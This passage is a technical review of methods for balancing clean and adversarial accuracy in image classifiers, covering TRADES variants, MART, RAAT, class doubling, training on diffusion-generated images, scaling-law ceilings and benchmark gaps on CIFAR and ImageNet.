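The loss has no label term for the robust network. When Cui and colleagues added one, accuracy under PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50%. The squared error also trains the natural network, so it can move towards logits that the robust network can match. Only the robust network is needed after training.

The TRADES penalty pulls the deployed network's clean prediction towards its attacked one, whereas here the natural network's clean prediction is pulled instead. Cui and colleagues compared the methods on the same 34-layer wide network, with ResNet-18 as the natural network.

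| Training | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| Boundary guidance | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| Boundary guidance with KL penalty, β = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

Without the KL penalty, guidance raises natural accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points on CIFAR-100, with no loss of robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 gain is partly due to a weak baseline. Picot and colleagues' TRADES network of the same design reached 59.62% natural accuracy, but the guided network still beats it by more than ten points. Cui and colleagues think the natural logits help because they contain information about which classes are similar, for example that a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. This information would matter more with 100 classes than with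 ten.

The gain didn't carry over to SVHN. In Levi and Kontorovich's comparison, a guided network had 63.38% accuracy under PGD but 40.83% under AutoAttack, while TRADES had 54.13% and 49.50%. The guided network's drop of more than 22 points suggests gradient masking.

### Giving some images more weight

TRADES gives the KL penalty the same weight for every image. It therefore also rewards agreement between the clean and attacked predictions when both are wrong. MART, a method from 2020 whose name stands for misclassification-aware adversarial training, changes the weight and brings the label back into the attacked term:

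$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\!\big(1 - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two terms raise the correct class's probability on the attacked image and lower that of its strongest rival. The last factor shrinks the KL penalty when the network is confident and correct on the clean image. In the earlier three-class example, the correct class had a probability of 0.786 on the clean image, so the penalty keeps 21% of its weight. The penalty makes up about 19% of the MART loss at β = 6, compared with 88% of the TRADES loss.

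Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with MART and with TRADES. MART was more accurate under ten-step PGD, at 53.61% against 52.14%, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was 46.70%, 0.9 points below TRADES. Its natural accuracy of 77.93% was also 1.7 points lower. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, MART was up to about one point more robust than TRADES, but its natural accuracy was between 2.7 and 7.1 points lower. One reason for the lower natural accuracy may be that the label has no direct effect on the clean prediction in the MART loss.

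It is also unclear whether misclassified images should get a stronger KL penalty. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that matching two wrong predictions may be unnecessary or even harmful. Giving more weight to images near the decision boundary has worked even worse. GAIRAT, which does this, had 78.70% natural and 37.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in figures Wang and colleagues collected.

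### Separating the two objectives

On many images, the cross-entropy term makes a clean prediction more confident while the KL term makes it less so. The KL gradient splits into two parts, and the improved KL loss (Cui et al., 2023) adjusts both. Its squared-error part trains the attacked prediction as well as the clean one, and its weights come from class averages instead of a single image's probabilities.

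Levi and Kontorovich separated the objectives more completely by doubling the number of classes. An unaltered image of a cat keeps the label "cat", while an attacked one gets the new label "adversarial cat", so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes during training. The training attack pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. At test time, the network scores each original class by the larger of its two probabilities, so "cat" and "adversarial cat" both count as "cat".

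With a 34-layer wide network, this gave 95.01% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.42 points below natural training. Robust accuracy was 40.08%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. A weight on the adversarial classes controls the balance:

| Weight on adversarial classes | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.81% | 18.40% | 57.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.70% | 34.56% | 65.1% |
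| 1 | 95.01% | 40.08% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 93.52% | 42.97% | 68.2% |
| 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% | 69.2% |

Training became unstable above a weight of about 10. At 8, the average is almost the same as the 69.0% for TRADES. Doubling the classes therefore gives a combination of high natural accuracy and moderate robustness that TRADES doesn't reach, but it doesn't raise both accuracies.

Robust accuracy was 40.08% against an attacker who knows how the network combines the paired classes, and 50.31% against one who ignores this step. Levi and Kontorovich call the stronger attacker unrealistic, but robust accuracy concerns every permitted change to an image, however the attacker finds it, so the lower figure should be compared with TRADES.

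Extra classes can help only if attacked images differ recognisably from unaltered ones. The two kinds of image don't differ this way in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, and the theorem's limit applies to any rule for choosing the final class, however many labels the network uses internally. On CIFAR-10, the doubled network had 54.61% accuracy under PGD, 14.5 percentage points more than under AutoAttack. Levi and Kontorovich attribute the gap to adversarial classes that have become specialised to images made by PGD.

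Their comparison also includes Generalist, which trains one network for each objective and regularly combines the networks' weights. On CIFAR-10, it had 91.03% natural accuracy, six points above TRADES, and 52.91% robust accuracy, nearly the same as TRADES. On SVHN, however, its robust accuracy was 45.41%, about four points below TRADES.

### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues based their own method on an experiment with images close to the decision boundary. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected the images that it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images changed natural accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy, and a weak attack gave better results than a full one. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

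They concluded that full attacks on boundary images add noise and make the boundary needlessly complicated. In their view, the deeper cause of the trade-off is a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal values. Robust Alignment is their name for the ideal in which these values change in proportion to the perturbation while the predicted class stays the same. If $h(x)$ is the output of any layer and $x'$ the attacked image, then for every μ between 0 and 1

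$$h\big(x + \mu(x'-x)\big) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big)$$

The training method, RAAT, approaches this in two ways:

1. It attacks boundary images with only a tenth of the usual radius. The other images get the full attack, and both kinds keep their original labels.
2. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, attacks both, and blends the results. A penalty then pulls the prediction on the blend towards the same blend of the predictions on the two unattacked copies.

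Wang and colleagues showed that, for small perturbations, the penalty depends on the network's second and higher derivatives. It therefore discourages curvature but allows predictions to change at a steady rate, unlike the KL penalty, which discourages any change.

The table shows RAAT's results and their differences, in percentage points, from those of adversarial training and TRADES, with natural accuracy first. All figures are averages of three runs, and "wide" means a 28-layer network.

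| Dataset and network | RAAT, natural | RAAT, robust | Change from adversarial training | Change from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.69% | 47.94% | +0.8, +1.2 | +4.0, +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.54% | 51.76% | +0.1, +0.8 | +2.2, −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.53% | 25.65% | +2.0, +0.6 | +3.1, +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.89% | 27.81% | −0.1, +0.5 | +0.4, +0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.77% | 17.88% | +0.5, +0.8 | 0.0, +1.3 |
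| Tiny ImageNet, wide | 49.32% | 21.30% | +1.5, +1.3 | −1.8, +1.3 |

RAAT is more robust than adversarial training in all six comparisons, and its natural accuracy is higher or practically the same, though the gains are modest. Cons-AT, an older method that also compares two altered copies, comes close to RAAT on the small network, with 83.42% natural and 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The results don't confirm the explanation in terms of internal values. A simpler reading of the boundary experiment is that the network can't become robust on these images, so a full attack on them only lowers accuracy. This would also fit the account in which hard examples contain a useful signal weaker than ε.

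### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

On CIFAR-10, squared error, helper examples and boundary guidance all still improve natural accuracy when robustness is measured with AutoAttack and data and network size are equal. Increases in robust accuracy are mostly below one point. But TRADES with its standard settings is not the strongest baseline. Wang and colleagues list ordinary adversarial training with weights averaged during training at 83.50% natural and 49.89% robust accuracy, on a network about the size of ResNet-18. Without any change to the loss, this method comes close to clipped squared error (83.75% and 49.57%) and has higher robust accuracy than RAAT.

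The newer methods gain less over baselines that already include weight averaging. ReBAT, a 2023 method that also limits robust overfitting, has 82.09% natural and 50.72% robust accuracy on the same type of network. RPAT, a 2025 method that encourages predictions to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, reaches 82.27% and 50.75%. When Wang and colleagues added their two changes to ReBAT, natural accuracy rose by 0.7 points to 82.76% and robust accuracy by 0.9 points to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, the same changes added 0.8 and 0.5 points.

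## How much natural accuracy do robust classifiers give up today?

On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks now classify about 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly. That is about two percentage points below an ordinary wide residual network and six below the best ordinary classifier of any design. The TRADES model released in 2019 was ten points below an ordinary network of the same type. Most of the improvement since then has come from more training images and larger networks.

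### The latest results

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This is slightly above the 71.0% of AdvXL, a large-scale form of adversarial training from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The AdvXL network had 83.9% natural accuracy, while the best ordinary ImageNet classifier has 91.0%.

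*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a network that never trains on attacked images. The highest robust accuracy for a deterministic network in RobustBench's catalogue is 75.28%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first network's predictions are partly random, so the attack averages its gradients over 20 runs, but it can still miss weaknesses because of the randomness.

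Large vision-language models lose less natural accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. One such model, CLIP, learns to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on the benchmark's labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using about a billion images from the web. The table compares ΔCLIP with an ordinary CLIP model on ImageNet and four related test sets.

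| Test set | Ordinary CLIP, natural | ΔCLIP, natural | ΔCLIP, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool ordinary networks) | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% |

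The robust model loses only 1.8 points on ImageNet but 31.4 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. On drawings, it is more accurate than the ordinary model. This pattern fits the feature account, since fine texture can help to identify a difficult photograph but is mostly missing from a drawing. The comparison is imperfect, however, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than the ordinary model and was trained on more images. Both advantages probably make the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is.

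Ordinary pretraining doesn't bring the same benefit. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), a transformer was pretrained on unaltered ImageNet photographs and then adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 85.04% natural accuracy and 43.60% accuracy under 20-step PGD, no better than networks from 2019.

### 186 robust models and their ordinary counterparts

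Papers on robust classifiers usually report natural and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary network would be. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, compares each of 186 robust models in RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and with the best ordinary model of any kind. The gaps below are in percentage points of natural accuracy.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean natural accuracy | Mean gap to similar architecture | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Same gap, ten most robust models |
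|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The smaller gap for ℓ2 attacks is not surprising, because these attacks are much weaker. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that the ℓ2 attacker may use.

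The averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate the current gap. On CIFAR-10, the mean natural accuracy of robust models rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% to 77.4% over the same years. The best ordinary ImageNet model improved by much less, from 87.5% to 91.0%.

The comparison by architecture is approximate. *VanillaBench* found matches for 184 models, but 94 of these are substitutes, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact network. For example, a 70-layer wide network is assigned the 95.34% accuracy of a 40-layer one, although the benchmark's own figure for an ordinary 28-layer wide network is 96.0%. The larger network's true baseline is probably higher, which would widen its gap.

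On CIFAR-100, the substitutes seem to have caused an error in the other direction. The benchmark lists the most robust network, which has 75.13% natural accuracy, as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary 28-layer wide network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore too high. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with exact matches, the mean is 14.0 points. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 means little, giving 7.9 points for ℓ∞ attacks and 4.0 for ℓ2 attacks. The ImageNet mean stays the same because all 30 matches count as exact.

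The models also differ in their training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra images, while most ordinary baselines did not. The catalogue ends in 2024 and leaves out AdvXL, so its most robust ImageNet model reaches 62.12% robust accuracy, nine points below AdvXL.

### Training on generated images

The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from artificial images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, made them with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Their procedure had three steps:

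1. Train the diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images.
2. Have it generate images of each class, and use the requested class as the label.
3. Train a classifier on a mixture of original and generated images, with originals making up 20% to 30% of each batch.

For the third step they used the TRADES loss with β = 5, almost the same setting as in 2019. They also averaged the weights during training. The first row of the table is an earlier network by Gowal and colleagues. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

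| Network | Generated images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 layers | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 28 layers | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 28 layers | 50 million | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| 70 layers | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 70 layers | 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 70 layers | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Natural and robust accuracy both rise with the number of images and the size of the network. But the networks trained on more images also trained for longer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. With 20 million images and 2,400 passes, the 28-layer network reached 92.44% natural and 67.31% robust accuracy, slightly better than with 50 million images and 1,600 passes. Beyond some point, longer training seems to help at least as much as more images.

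The quality of the images matters too. An earlier 70-layer network trained on 100 million images from an older diffusion model reached only 88.74% natural and 66.11% robust accuracy. Some of the difference may come from better labels, because the older model generated images without being given a class, and a classifier had to label them afterwards.

These results complicate the idea that robust training simply lacks data. The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 images, so its pictures contain no information about the classes beyond what was in those images. The half a million unlabelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues used for robust self-training do add new information. The gains from generated images therefore mean that earlier robust training left much of the information in the original dataset unused.

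New photographs can still raise accuracy a lot. On Tiny ImageNet, a 28-layer network had 51.56% natural accuracy without generated images. Adding a million images from a diffusion model trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised this to 53.62%. A million images from a model trained on all of ImageNet raised natural accuracy to 65.19% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 31.30%. But Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second diffusion model may have learned from some of the test images.

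Training on generated images could also inflate benchmark results. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues point to the strong similarity between large generated training sets and the benchmark's test images. If the generated images resemble the test images more than new photographs would, the accuracies in the table would overstate how well these networks classify other images.

### A billion images from the web

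ImageNet shows the same pattern with real photographs. AdvXL reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by starting with small images and weak attacks of one or two steps, then switching briefly to full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test with a small network, training on images at half the usual width and height cut the computation in the first stage by three quarters, but lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0.

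This saving let Wang, Li and colleagues vary the size of the network, the dataset and the length of training. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet's 1.3 million | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | none | 75.0% | 55.0% |
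| ViT-H | none | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 13 million, same length of training | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The fourth row gives the clearest evidence that the training data matters. ViT-L saw as many training examples as in the second row, but from a larger and more varied collection, and natural and robust accuracy both rose by about one point. Increasing only the model's size helped less reliably. ViT-H was no more robust than the smaller ViT-L when trained on the original ImageNet images alone, but it was more robust with 13 million additional images.

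Natural accuracy rises by 9.9 points and robust accuracy by 15.2 from the first row to the last. The researchers did not use the TRADES penalty in any of these runs. They used plain adversarial training, with cross-entropy on the labelled datasets and a caption-matching loss on the web images.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that had worked for language models:

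$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. $E$ was about 0.56 with one of the best available generators, and the fit gave 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

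The formula was useful for choosing a network's size. For the same amount of computation as the 70-layer network by Wang, Pang and colleagues, it gave a smaller network and more images as the best choice. The resulting network had fewer than a third as many weights. It reached 93.11% natural and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the larger network. With more computation, a 94-layer network reached 93.68% and 73.71%.

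The remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. This is much higher than the 67.49% ceiling that Zhang and Sun calculated from Bayes errors, even though they used a radius only a quarter as large. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

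The ceiling is an extrapolation from runs whose robust accuracies were all well below it. The formula also assumes that some loss remains at infinite scale, unless the fit gives $E = 0$. A different formula could fit the same runs and level off elsewhere, although the team's second formula gave a similar value, 0.52, for a perfect generator.

### Can people recognise the attacked images?

The same paper tests the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. AutoAttack made the 94-layer network fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the original and attacked versions of these images, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The team members' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

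Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

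Assuming people would recognise all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted ceiling, but may be partly a coincidence. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often. The estimate also relies on only three people from one research team, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

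The result matters for the Bayes account because distances between training images had suggested that the classes were far apart. People assigned about 280 of the invalid images to another class, so a permitted change seems to have moved each of them across the boundary that people use. If the Bayes classifier agrees with people on these images, its boundary error at 8/255 is at least about 2.8%. The Bayes boundary would then lie within 8/255 of some CIFAR-10 images, but this would not show that moving it away from them reduces natural accuracy.

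### Improving a network after training

Two methods from 2024 change the balance between natural and robust accuracy without training a new network. MeanSparse replaces the network's internal values with their averages when they are close to them, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The table compares the MeanSparse networks in *VanillaBench* with earlier networks of the same design.

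| Dataset and network | Natural, without | Natural, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94-layer wide network | 93.68% | 93.6% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-layer wide network | 75.22% | 75.13% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L transformer | 78.9% | 78.80% | 59.6% | 62.12% |

In each case, natural accuracy is about 0.1 points lower and robust accuracy is 1.6 to 2.5 points higher. Replacing values with a constant removes their gradients, which could cause gradient masking. Testing with Square Attack provides some protection against this, but a stronger attack designed for the method could still lower robust accuracy.

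MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, at 4.27 points, which corresponds to a natural accuracy of 95.23%. It combines the output probabilities of an accurate network, $g$, and a robust one, $h$. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

with a weight α above 1/2. Suppose α is 0.6 and an unaltered photograph shows a cat. The robust network wrongly prefers "dog" by 60% to 40%, but the accurate one gives "cat" 98%. The mixture gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.40 ≈ 0.63, so the accurate network corrects the mistake.

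Under attack, the accurate network may give "dog" a probability of 100%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 90%, the mixture gives "cat" 54% and remains correct. The mixture always predicts the robust network's top class when that class leads every other by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.67 here. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers, even under attack, and less confident when it is wrong. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's outputs before mixing to increase this difference in confidence.

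The mixture loses some of the robust network's robustness. If an attack reduces the robust network's probability for "cat" to 75%, that network is still right, but the mixture gives "cat" only 45% and misclassifies the image. The mixture also takes more computation, because every prediction requires running two networks. The gain in natural accuracy comes from the accurate network, so it doesn't show that a single robust network could be as accurate.

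### What the shrinking gap implies

The limited-data account predicts that natural and robust accuracy rise together as datasets grow, and they did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 also fits the account, because that dataset has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. In experiments with certified networks, Prach and Lampert found that robust accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as data increase. It was still near the flat start of the curve for small subsets of CIFAR-100 but was already levelling off for handwritten digits.

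The Bayes account concerns the loss in natural accuracy that would remain with unlimited data, which nobody has measured. The two-point gap between the robust network and an ordinary wide network on CIFAR-10 could underestimate this loss, because only the robust network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. It could also overestimate the loss, because the robust networks used β = 5, and a lower value would raise natural accuracy but reduce robustness.

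Natural accuracy is now improving slowly. Going from the 70-layer network of 2023 to the 94-layer one of 2024 added 3.0 points of robust accuracy but only 0.4 points of natural accuracy. The remaining gap could be permanent, but the scaling laws don't establish this, since their ceiling applies to robust accuracy. Natural accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy, so if the predicted ceiling is right, the unavoidable loss of natural accuracy at 8/255 is at most about ten points and may be zero.
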